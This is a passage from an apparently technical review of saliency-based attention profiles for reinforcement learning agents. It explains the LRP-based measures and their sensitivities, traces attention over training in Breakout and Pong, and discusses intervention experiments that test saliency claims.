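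- R_o^k(x) is therefore the fraction of unit k's relevance that falls on object o.

In an invented example with one image, three hidden units have relevance 6, 3 and 1. The first two account for 90% of the total, so the third is excluded. The first unit has 50% of its map on the ball and 20% on the paddle. The second has 10% on the ball and 60% on the paddle. The rest of both maps falls on the background.

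h(ball) = 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3

h(paddle) = 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.0

The background receives the remaining 2.7. The ball has 37% of the total relevance and the paddle 33%, or 52% and 48% if only the listed objects are counted. Beylier and colleagues report their profiles as proportions and add the background only when they compare saliency methods. A figure such as "60% on the bricks" therefore appears to mean 60% of the relevance on listed objects, without indicating how much fell elsewhere. These shares also depend on each other, so if relevance moves from the ball to the background, the paddle's share of the listed objects rises even though its own relevance is unchanged.

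The profile also depends on whether relevance is averaged across images before or after it is converted to percentages. LRP distributes the network's output, so an image with a larger output has more total relevance. Suppose the output is 10 in one image, with 20% of the relevance on the ball, and 1 in another, with 80% on the ball. The formula averages first, which gives the ball 2.8 out of 11, or 25%. Averaging the two percentages gives 50%. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided by the average pixel relevance of each frame because better-trained networks tend to predict higher values. Without this step, those networks would appear to give every object more attention.

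### Three ways to account for size

The h-profile adds up relevance over all of an object's pixels, which gives large objects an advantage. Two earlier measures correct for size. In 2024, Beylier and colleagues used the same formula but divided each object's sum by V, the number of its pixels with non-zero relevance:

mean relevance = (1/V) · Σ_{p∈P_o} R_p^k(x)

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided an object's share of the relevance by its share of the area:

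r = (relevance on object / total relevance) · (area of frame / area of object)

If relevance were spread evenly over the screen, every object would have a relative relevance of 1. The table shows all three measures for an invented frame of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. For simplicity, the example uses a single map in which every pixel has some relevance.

| Item | Pixels | Sum | Mean per pixel | Relative relevance |
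|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 20% | 5% | 353 |
| Paddle | 20 | 10% | 0.5% | 35 |
| Bricks | 700 | 40% | 0.057% | 4 |
| Background | 6,332 | 30% | 0.005% | 0.3 |

The bricks rank first by sum, but the ball ranks first by the other two measures. The rankings differ because the measures capture different properties of the relevance. The sum measures how much of the network's output LRP traces to the bricks as a whole. Relative relevance is better for finding where the relevance is most concentrated. The 2024 mean describes how intense the relevance is on the parts of an object that have any.

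The choice between summed and relative relevance matters much less when researchers compare two agents on the same object. If the first agent has 40% of its relevance on the bricks and a second has 10% in the same frame, their relative relevance is 4 and 1. Both measures differ by a factor of four because the bricks cover the same area for both agents. A finding that one algorithm attends to the bricks more than another therefore doesn't depend on the correction for area, but a claim that an agent attends to the bricks more than to the ball does.

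The 2024 mean is less stable in this respect because V, the number of pixels with any relevance, however small, can differ between agents. If the same 40% fell on only 10 of the 700 brick pixels, the mean would rise from 0.057% to 4% per pixel, while the sum would stay the same.

Another advantage of the sum is that relevance can be regrouped into larger regions without changing the total, as Lapuschkin and colleagues note. If a researcher divides the bricks into six rows, the six entries add up to the original entry for the bricks. But the ranking can change. In the invented frame, the rows would average less than 7% each, so a typical row would rank below the paddle. The claim that the agent attends most to the bricks therefore depends partly on counting them as one object.

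Relative relevance is sensitive to how tightly the label fits the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues added two pixels of padding on every side of the ball. If the invented ball is a 2 by 2 square, this padding turns it into a 6 by 6 square of 36 pixels. Even if the padded square captured 25% of the relevance instead of 20%, the relative relevance would fall from 353 to 49. Values from two studies are comparable only if both draw their regions the same way.

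Padding can be useful with saliency methods that produce less precise maps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated their measurements with gradients, the tunnel received no saliency, and the area around the ball received more than the ball itself, so a tight label would miss most of that signal. They suggest that the gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the predicted values most.

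Image classification research uses similar measures. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark measures the share of relevance inside an object's outline, called "relevance mass accuracy". This share can be treated as accuracy because each question is about a known object, such as the only small cyan sphere in a question about that sphere's material. An attention profile uses the same kind of share, but the object the agent should be using is unknown, so a high share does not show that either the map or the agent is right.

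The benchmark also has a rank-based measure. For an object that covers n pixels, it takes the n highest-scoring pixels in the frame and calculates the percentage that lie on the object. In the invented frame, the ball would score 100% if its four pixels were the four highest-scoring ones. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are, so a few extreme pixels cannot dominate it.

### Objects attended together

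A profile with 50% on the ball and 50% on the paddle could come from hidden units that each respond to one object or from units that respond to both. Beylier and colleagues introduced a combinatorial metric in 2024 to tell these cases apart. For a set of objects T, such as the ball and the agent's paddle, it adds up the relevance of the units that attend to exactly that set:

c(T) = (1/N) · Σ_x Σ_{k∈S} R_k(x) · δ_k(x; T)

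The term δ is 1 if unit k attends to every object in T and to no others, and 0 if not. A unit attends to an object if the object's mean relevance is more than 25% of the highest mean relevance that any object has in that unit's map. (The printed formula requires exactly zero relevance for objects outside T, but the accompanying description treats the 25% threshold as the cut-off.)

Suppose a unit's mean relevance is 8 for the ball, 3 for the agent's paddle and 1 for the opponent's paddle. The threshold is 2, so the unit counts towards the combination of ball and agent's paddle. If the value for the agent's paddle were 1.9 instead of 3, the unit would count towards the ball alone, and the metric would not record its weaker response to the paddle. With a threshold of 10%, the unit would count towards all three objects.

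Beylier and colleagues computed the metric with thresholds from 0 to 1 for 20 trained agents per version of their Pong game. The threshold affects the result. Near 0, the combination includes objects with almost any trace of relevance, and near 1 it includes only the most relevant object. The researchers chose 25% to avoid both extremes. No independent evidence shows that 25% is the right threshold, so a conclusion drawn from the metric should hold for a range of thresholds.

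In all three versions of the game, trained agents mostly had units that attended only to one or both balls, to balls and the agent's paddle, or to balls and the opponent's paddle. Six objects allow 63 combinations, so the dominance of these few is informative. It is still unclear what the units compute, because a unit that becomes active when the ball is high or the paddle is low would register the same combination as one that measures the distance between them. The later h-profile study works with single objects only.

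### How much the settings matter

Beylier and colleagues tested the number of images and the 90% threshold for hidden units together with a Sobol analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from each setting. For an agent in each game, they sampled 3,072 combinations, with 5 to 200 images and thresholds from 10% to 100%. The number of images affected the profile's values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few images. Since computing time grows with the number of images, they used 50.

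If the ball's share varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 50 independent images has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 9 for 5 images and 1.4 for 200. The real errors are probably larger, because frames from the same episode resemble each other. Fifty images would therefore be enough to distinguish 20% from 60%, but not 20% from 23%. Using the same images for every agent helps, because an unusual selection of frames then affects all of them.

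The profile could be stable across hidden-unit thresholds because the LRP rule makes the maps of different units converge, as Sixt and colleagues found in other networks. Keeping one unit or all 512 would then give nearly the same profile, whether or not that profile is reliable.

A second study, by Beylier and colleagues, examined the labels. They took one agent trained to park a remote-controlled car with a joystick and labelled 100 of its observations at four levels of detail. The coarsest level had four objects: the simulated user, the car, the target and the controller. The next separated the user's muscles from the skeleton. The third had 15 parts, such as the thumb, the wheels and the thumbstick, and the finest used every geometric shape in the simulator.

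They then damaged the labels by swapping an object's label for another, reassigning an object to the background, or expanding an object's borders, each with an adjustable probability. For each setting, they compared the profile from the damaged labels with the clean one using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and grows as they diverge.

Coarse labels were more sensitive to the loss of an object, and the finest labels were more sensitive to swaps. Beylier and colleagues attribute this to how attention is distributed. If four objects receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the attention, losing the one with the largest share raises the others to 50%, 33% and 17%. Losing one of fifty small parts changes the shares very little. They advise caution at the finest level, where the parts may be smaller than the saliency map can resolve. The study used a single agent and three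 random repetitions per setting, so it illustrates how labelling errors behave but doesn't establish their general size.

In the third study, Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on versions of their custom Pong with different sizes or speeds, using three agents per version, and kept only the versions that the agents learned. Attention to a double-sized ball rose even before any training, so that rise cannot reflect a learned strategy. If the ball doubles in height and width, it covers four times as many pixels, and the sum over those pixels can grow even if the network treats each pixel the same way. Repeating the experiment with relative relevance, which divides out the extra area, would show how much of the rise is due to area alone.

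Other changes appeared only during training. With the large ball, attention to the paddles fell as the agents learned, whereas in the standard game it rose slightly. The large-ball agents learned the game in about 2 million steps, compared with 3 million in the standard version and 5 million when all the objects were smaller. Beylier and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards a strategy that relies more on tracking the ball.

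Changing the speed is a cleaner test because the objects look the same in any single frame. When only the ball moved faster, the agents gave much more attention to their own paddle, which eventually received more than the opponent's. Training took about 4 million steps instead of 3 million. A plausible reason is that a faster ball leaves less margin for error in positioning the paddle. However, a faster ball's positions are also further apart across the four stacked frames, which may affect the saliency map directly. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate such measurement effects from changes in strategy.

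### What object labels cannot express

To play Pong well, an agent has to know how far the ball is above or below the paddle and which way the ball is moving. Both are relations rather than sets of pixels, so neither can have an entry in the profile. Beylier and colleagues list distances and velocities among the features that object labels may obscure.

Suppose one agent moves its paddle according to the vertical gap between ball and paddle. A second agent uses the ball's height to predict where the ball will land, and uses the paddle's height only to keep the paddle from hitting the wall. Both could have a profile of 60% ball and 40% paddle, but they would react differently if the paddle started from an unusual position.

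Labeling objects separately in each frame of the stack would help a little in showing whether an agent uses velocity. For example, the ball could have one entry for the latest frame and another for the earliest. If the agent uses only the ball's current position, the entry for the earliest frame should be low. But if both entries are high, the agent may be using the difference between the positions or averaging them, and the profile doesn't distinguish the two. The simulated arm avoids part of this problem because its joint velocities are separate inputs, so each can have its own entry.

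A researcher can also define a region by its relation to an object, as Lapuschkin and colleagues defined the tunnel by the missing bricks. In Pong, the strip of screen between the ball and the paddle could be such a region. But this works only for relations that someone has thought of in advance, and relevance in the strip would show that the network is sensitive to those pixels, not that it measures the gap. Beylier and colleagues propose combining their profiles with relational descriptions of the scene or with causal probing, which alters a quantity and observes the effect. To probe the gap, a researcher would move the ball and the paddle up or down together, which changes their heights but not the distance between them.

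## Following the profile through training

Researchers produce an attention trajectory by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, at regular intervals during training. They then compute a profile for each checkpoint and plot each object's share against training time, next to the reward curve.

### How often to measure

Checkpoint spacing limits which events can be ordered from a trajectory. If the ball gains attention at 100,000 steps and the paddle at 150,000, checkpoints saved every 200,000 steps will show both changes at once.

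Beylier and colleagues chose an interval for each game and algorithm based on how long the score took to start rising. In Breakout the interval was 300 for A2C, 200 for PPO and 50,000 for DQN and QR-DQN. They don't state the unit, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because A2C and PPO played 100 copies of the game at once. If the interval counts steps in each copy, A2C's interval of 300 amounts to 30,000 steps of play.

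This rule requires a reward curve from an earlier run. A simpler approach is to save often and decide later which checkpoints to profile. The Atari network has about 1.7 million weights, which take up roughly 7 megabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints need about 7 gigabytes. The researcher can profile every twentieth checkpoint, then profile more of them in the stretches where something changes.

In the method's qualitative forerunner, Greydanus and colleagues compared models at much wider intervals, ten million frames apart over 40 million frames of training. They laid heatmaps over scenes from games that fully trained agents had played. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused. Later, the actor's saliency settled on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the corner where the agent would tunnel. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps centred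 on the shield in front of the ship. Later agents' maps highlighted targets. In Pong, the maps changed only slightly, with more saliency on the ball. These comparisons show that attention changes during training, but they cover too few models and scenes, and the scenes were selected, so they cannot establish the order of the changes.

### Why every checkpoint gets the same images

Taking images from the agent's own play at each checkpoint can distort the comparison, because better play changes what is on the screen. Suppose a Breakout network gives each brick pixel 0.1 units of relevance, and the ball and paddle 30 units together. A beginner's screen has 700 brick pixels, so the bricks receive 70% of the 100 units. A skilled agent clears half the wall, which leaves the bricks with 35 of 65 units, or 54%. The bricks' share has fallen by 16 points although the weights are the same.

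A fixed set of images rules this out. Beylier and colleagues add that it saves computing time and works even for agents that never produce suitable screens themselves, such as a Space Invaders agent that has stopped shooting.

The researchers built each fixed Atari set from the play of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents, taking three inputs from each agent and keeping 50 of the 60. To see whether using these fixed sets mattered, they repeated the Breakout analysis with images generated afresh at each measurement. For all four algorithms, the general course of the trajectories and the final profiles agreed with those from the fixed set. The main differences were in the amount of attention on the ball and the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN at around 1 million and 4 million steps.

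Neither algorithm supplied any of the fixed images, but neither did PPO, whose trajectories differed less. A DQN agent may clear the bricks in a different order from an A2C agent. If so, the fixed set measures its response to screens it rarely sees. The comparison makes this an unlikely explanation for the final Breakout profiles, but the heights and timing in the middle of a DQN trajectory are less certain. Beylier and colleagues report no such comparison for the other three Atari games. Researchers could test the effect of the image source by drawing equal numbers of images from all four algorithms and computing a separate profile for each source. The source doesn't matter if DQN's trajectory looks the same on A2C's screens as on its own.

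A fixed set of screens also includes situations that early checkpoints never reached in play. An untrained network's response to a half-cleared wall indicates what it would do with such a screen, but not what was guiding its play at the time.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout

The earliest quantitative trajectory that Beylier and colleagues identify comes from a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. Lapuschkin's group trained a DQN agent for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They did this six times and ran all 1,200 resulting networks on the same recorded game. Their published curves cover a sequence of 500 frames.

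Relative relevance rose first on the ball and a few epochs later on the paddle. On the tunnel region, where the agent has cleared the outermost columns of bricks, it rose from about epoch 50 to about epoch 80 and then stayed almost constant.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the order by how directly each object is linked to reward. The ball's position and direction show when the player is about to win points or lose a ball, and a network can learn to predict these events without being able to play. The paddle affects the score only later, by keeping the ball in the game. A tunnel leads to points after a long series of hits.

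They also noticed that the networks picked out the ball reliably before they could play even moderately well. In their reading, the convolutional filters had already learned to respond to moving objects, while the layers above could not yet turn those responses into sensible moves. Comparing three network designs gave some support to this division of labour:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden fully connected layer | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
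|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 512 units | Early, ball first | From about epoch 50 |
| Shallower | 2 | 256 units | About 5 epochs later | In two stages, ending higher |
| Small | 3 | None | Very early | Never in focus |

The small network learned to follow the ball with its paddle but returned it only three times out of four, and its scores stayed below human level. It had the filters to find the objects, but without the hidden layer it did not develop the longer-term strategy. The shallower network also had fewer filters and hidden units, so depth may not be the only reason for the delay.

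The size of the replay buffer changed the timing too. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried capacities of 50,000, 1 million and 5 million game situations, and relevance moved to the tunnel in all three cases. With the smallest buffer, the shift began earlier, was more gradual and ended with less relevance on the tunnel than with the largest. They suggest that a large buffer stays filled for a long time with short, clumsy games from the start of training, whereas a small one discards them quickly but holds too few examples of skilled play.

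Whether the tunnel stage appears depends on the saliency method. Gradients assign the tunnel no saliency, so the shift toward it is missing from the trajectory that Lapuschkin and colleagues measured with gradients.

### Early changes in four Atari games

Beylier and colleagues extended the measurement to Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents for each combination of game and algorithm. In Breakout, attention to the bricks and the score display fell quickly under all four algorithms, while attention to the ball and the agent's paddle rose. These shifts came before the agents' scores improved noticeably. In the other three games, too, most of the change came early and was broadly similar under every algorithm. One exception was that A2C agents in Pong focused more on the opponent's score early in training than the other agents did.

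The algorithms' profiles diverged later, when those of DQN and QR-DQN shifted back towards the bricks in Breakout. The early similarity therefore seems to come from the shared game, network design and images used for measurement. The similarity also appeared with the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur methods.

Part of the early change may occur because the network loses the bias towards large shapes that it had before training, since the bricks and score digits are larger than the ball. A fall in their share during the first measurements does not necessarily mean that the agent used them and then stopped.

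### The order in custom Pong

Beylier and colleagues observed a more detailed sequence in their custom Pong games. They trained ten A2C agents on each of the three versions. In all three, attention centred first on the displayed scores, then on the ball or balls, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on the agent's own paddle. The agents' scores improved at the same time as this last shift.

Their 2024 study described the same order using the combinatorial metric, which counts hidden units by the set of objects they respond to. It called the opening stage "noise" because attention was spread over many combinations that later vanished. In the two-ball versions, the units first responded to both balls together and only later to each one separately.

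To compare agents that learned at different speeds, Beylier and colleagues defined the onset of a stage as the moment when the first of its combinations exceeds 25% of its own maximum, and expressed it as a percentage of the time the agent took to reach its best score. For example, if a combination peaks at 12% of the total, its threshold is 3%. If it passes 3% at 1.5 million steps and the agent reaches its best score at 3 million, the onset is 50%. The order of onsets was consistent across agents and versions.

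One hypothesis is that attention goes first to the objects whose movement is most simply related to reward. The ball's path directly determines who scores. The opponent's paddle tracks the ball and is built to score, so its movement is also related to reward. The agent's own paddle moves almost at random at first and has little effect on the result until the agent learns to control it.

If this explanation is right, attention to the opponent's paddle should develop later, or not at all, in a game where the paddle moves independently of the ball. The existing games do not test this. If attention to the paddle still developed second, a visual explanation would become more plausible, such as filters that respond to any moving bright bar.

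### Does attention lead learning?

A score can stay flat while an agent improves, so these time courses don't establish that agents learn where to look before they learn to play. A Pong agent that used to miss the ball by 20 pixels and now misses by 5 still loses the point. Attention shares have no such threshold, so they can reflect a change in the weights well before the score does. To see whether attention is really ahead, a researcher could plot it against a finer measure of skill, such as the distance between paddle and ball when the ball arrives, and check whether the lead shrinks or vanishes.

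In the 2024 study, Beylier and colleagues picked the period of marked improvement by hand, which also weakens the link between attention to the agent's own paddle and rising scores. The coincidence would be more convincing if they had used a fixed rule, chosen before looking at the attention curves.

Predicting when an agent's score will rise is a stricter test of the profile than showing that the profile changes first, and nobody has yet run this test on these trajectories. The onset measure can't be used for prediction, because both the 25% threshold and the time scale depend on maxima that are known only after training. A proper test would involve training perhaps a hundred agents, including some that fail, and recording their profiles at an early checkpoint. A model fitted to half the agents would then predict when the others' scores rise. The profile would be useful only if it improved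 on predictions made from the early reward curve alone.

Failed runs matter here because an early shift that occurs in every agent cannot distinguish those that will succeed. The small Breakout network focused on the ball and paddle sooner than the standard one but never played well. DQN's result in Breakout is also ambiguous. Only DQN showed an early rise in attention to the bricks, and its score levelled off at about 200 while the other algorithms reached about 400. However, QR-DQN also came to favour the bricks and still reached about 400.

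*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five agents at five checkpoints on CoinRun, a platform game with changing levels. The DQN agent's saliency stayed diffuse and its reward stayed low and flat, which is consistent with a link between focus and learning. But the agent with the most structured maps, which received extra reward for situations it could not predict, was not among the two with the highest game rewards. The evidence is slight because Pandev tested only one game and judged the maps mostly by eye.

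Even a reliable forecast would not show whether attention to the paddle improves play or results from it. Better play produces longer rallies, which give the network more experience of its paddle meeting the ball, so higher scores could draw attention to the paddle as easily as the reverse. Fixed images do not rule this out, because they control what the network sees during measurement, not during training. The tunnel in Breakout may be a case of attention following play. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw networks trying to dig tunnels from roughly epoch 40, but the networks began to focus on the tunnel region at about epoch 50.

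Settling the matter requires an experiment that changes attention without changing the rest of training. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) comes close. Its method adds a learned attention mechanism to the agent and trains that mechanism by contrasting similar situations that led to different returns, so that it favours the features responsible for the difference. Agents trained this way learned robotic manipulation tasks from less experience, with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms. Directing a network towards relevant features can therefore speed up learning. However, the result doesn't show that shifts in an ordinary agent's saliency have the same effect, because the added attention is a working part of the network and the extra training signal may help in other ways too.

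A more direct experiment could use checkpoints from Breakout. The researcher would take the convolutional layers of an agent whose attention has moved to the ball and paddle but whose score has not yet risen, and put them into a new network with random upper layers. A comparison group would receive layers trained for just as long on a different task, such as reading the score display. If scores rise late because attention is slow to shift, the first group should improve sooner than the second.

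The reverse experiment would add a training penalty that keeps saliency on the agent's paddle low. If scores still rose as quickly as usual, the shift in saliency would seem to be a by-product of learning. But the network might avoid the penalty by relying on the paddle in a way that the saliency method misses, so the researcher would also have to hide or move the paddle and check whether the agent plays worse.

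## Testing whether the agent uses what the profile shows

If the ball has 50% of the attention in a Pong agent's profile, a natural interpretation is that the agent tracks the ball, but the profile contains only the percentage. Researchers can test this interpretation by changing something in the game or the network and checking whether the agent then behaves as predicted.

### From a percentage to a claim that can fail

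Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend stating every such interpretation in the same form:

{these objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}

The first part of the claim can come straight from a profile. The second describes what the network computes from those objects, which is hard to observe directly. The third describes what the agent does, so observing the agent's behavior can show that the claim is false.

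The apple-game agent places 70% of its attention on the lamp. The claim to test is that it has learned to read the apple's column from the lamp, and so will move the basket under the lit lamp even if the apple falls elsewhere. A researcher can test this by lighting the lamp above column 3 while the apple falls in column 8. The claim is false if the basket goes to column 8, while a move to column 3 is strong evidence for the claim because few other explanations predict that mistake. Removing the lamp would be a weaker test, because the claim would then predict only that the agent does worse, which could also happen because the screen looks unfamiliar.

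Vague wording can make a claim untestable. Atrey and colleagues cite a claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers, noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. They object that it is unclear what could disprove a "misunderstanding". It would be easier to test a claim about behaviour, such as that the agent fires at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same position, and more often than at empty water.

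### Three kinds of intervention

An Atari game draws each screen from a hidden state, such as the positions of the objects and the number of lives. Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by whether they change the pixels, the state, and the concepts that the claim is about. The examples here come from the apple game:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
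| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blur the apple on the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirror the whole game from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Move the apple to test its effect, while the lamp moves with it |

Most saliency methods that alter the input distort it, for example by blurring half the screen. The game could never draw such a screen, so the network's response to it may not indicate how the agent behaves in real play. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring, produces a screen that the game could draw. It also allows a clear prediction, because an agent that has learned to put the basket under the apple should do so in the mirrored game as well.

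The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causality and suggests a hand too thick to touch only one thing. If the lamp moves with the apple, the experimenter cannot tell which one the agent followed. The classification has no separate name for changes that alter one cue and keep the rest fixed, such as lighting the lamp above the wrong column. These changes make some of the most informative tests.

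*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a targeted change of this kind across 10,000 episodes. The experiment exchanged only the 12 entries for the player's inventory between two observations from each episode, one from 20% of the way through and one from 80%. Health, terrain and nearby creatures stayed the same. Both inequalities under test held in 8,906 episodes, or 89%. The exchanged inventories came from real play, so each part of the altered input was realistic, even if the combination was not.

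The right category for an intervention also depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the brick wall in Breakout sideways keeps its tunnel but changes the tunnel's distance from the ball. The shift is therefore semantics-preserving for a claim about tunnels in general, but fat-hand for a claim about nearby tunnels.

### How often researchers tested their claims

Researchers rarely ran such tests in the early years of saliency maps for reinforcement learning. Atrey and colleagues found that 11 of a set of 90 papers used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers contained 46 claims, all of which took the salient areas to be the agent's focus, and 40 of which also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims (7%) came with additional evidence.

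Annasamy and Sycara made two of the three claims. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the agent. It did not eat the pellet and carried on as in training. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the formation. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim, that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They let it play several games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

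The 46 claims behind the 7% figure are not independent, since 17 came from a single paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim. The survey covers work only up to 2019, and it measures how often researchers checked their claims, not how often the claims were wrong.

### A tunnel, a score display and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues examined how well such claims hold up by testing three of their own. They formed these claims in the usual way, by watching saliency maps over several episodes and noting common or unusual behaviour. For the experiments, they used A2C agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in ToyBox, a set of Atari games rewritten so that researchers can edit the game state. Each test used three saliency methods: gradients, blurring, and object saliency, which hides a whole object and measures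 how much the network's output changes.

The claim about Breakout was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, which left the tunnel intact. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, in case their distance from the tunnel mattered. The original pattern still did not return. Mirroring the wall, with or without the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

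The agent's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was. In the attention trajectory that Lapuschkin and colleagues measured in Breakout, relevance moved to the cleared outer columns of the wall, where agents usually dig, so the shift could reflect either a general concept of a tunnel or a response to gaps in those places. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency and not the path of the ball, so their agent might still have aimed at the relocated tunnel. Counting how many of its shots went into the gap would have tested this directly.

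In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same scores in the same order and could use them as a kind of clock. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways:

| Version | Score on the display |
|---|---|
| Reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
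| Random | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decreasing | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at each step |

Atrey and colleagues ran 50 games per version and followed the first 1,000 steps. Total reward differed from normal play in all four versions, typically because the agent died early. They single out the two versions with disordered scores as the ones that degraded performance. Saliency on the score display, however, stayed very close to its normal course throughout.

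They then checked whether reward and saliency at least departed from normal play together. With object saliency, the correlations were 0.041 for the fixed score, 0.119 for the decreasing one, 0.142 for the random one and 0.274 for the reset one. The highest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The main text reports only one of the four as statistically significant, although the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. This discrepancy matters little, because successive steps of a game are not independent, which makes the p-values unreliable. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. When an agent died, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps and kept its reward constant, so an early death affected both measures.

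The saliency maps correctly highlighted the score display, since changing it affected play, but they did not distinguish more harmful changes from less harmful ones. An attention profile would have the same limitation. The score display's share could be about 30% both in a game that the agent plays well and in one where it soon dies.

The third claim was that enemies near the player were more salient because the agent had learned to recognise and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For object saliency, they concluded that the two were unrelated, although the correlations for the five enemies ranged from about −0.30 to 0.12. With the blur method, all five correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies were slightly more salient.

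The relationship between enemy distance and saliency largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Correlations with distance then ranged from −0.06 to 0.04 for object saliency and from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction, for the blur method. Gradient saliency did not change with distance at all. The weak pattern in ordinary play probably arose because close enemies tend to appear in particular situations. The experiment is strong evidence against an effect of distance on saliency in this agent, but it does not show whether the agent avoids enemies. Testing that would require placing an enemy in the agent's path and recording whether the agent turns away.

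Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Their three hand-picked cases show that plausible explanations based on these maps can fail in simple games, with three different saliency methods, but not how often they fail.

### A cue that the experimenters planted

A second way to test saliency is to create an agent whose cue is known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues did this with their hint pixels, and the saliency maps distinguished the hint-reading agents from the controls in all three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). They trained the agents for 3 million frames to copy an expert agent rather than to maximize reward. Copying makes agents especially likely to rely on the hint, because the hint is the expert's most likely move.

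They then tested whether non-experts could use the maps. Thirty-one students watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students chose the agent with the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

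With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. The students also had to name the main information each agent used. For the hint-reading agent, 68% named the ball when they had no maps, and 68% named the hint pixels when they had them. Some still chose the ball with the maps because the agent attended to both in some frames.

The maps helped, but eight of the 31 students still picked the wrong agent. Everyone watched the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much.

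The planted cue was also unusually easy to find because it sat in a fixed position, away from the ball and paddle, and had no legitimate role in the game. Even so, an attention profile might have missed it, because the hint pixels would not be on a normal list of Breakout objects. Their relevance would count as background, which the standard profile leaves out. A large background entry is a reason to go back to the saliency maps and look for an unlisted cue.

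### Blinding an agent to one kind of object

Researchers can also change the network instead of the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps.

The researchers first looked for directions in the activity of the network's third convolutional layer that corresponded to types of object. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's 32 channels. To find these directions, they calculated how much each part of the layer contributed to the critic's estimate of success, then summarised the contributions with a small number of directions. They labelled each direction by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most strongly. One responded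 to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

If the labels were right, deleting the buzzsaw direction should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. For a direction v, the edit multiplies the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the layer's activity that lies along v and keeps everything at right angles to it. Here each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

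Hilton and colleagues tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by the object that caused them:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 37 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 1,276 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 36 | 469 | 97 | 7 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 3,220 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

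Both edits had the predicted effect. The first edit made failures from buzzsaws 34 times as common and did not increase other failures. The second edit also increased failures from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The edit caused 1,239 more buzzsaw failures than in the original game, which is 39% of the 3,183 added by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised this share to only about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had not found.

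This experiment is among the strongest evidence that saliency-based methods can identify something an agent uses. The screens remained normal, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the failures, and the other columns of the table serve as controls. Researchers could test attention profiles in a similar way. In a Breakout agent, they could switch off the hidden units whose saliency falls mostly on the bricks and compare the score with the one obtained by instead switching off equally relevant units that respond to other objects.

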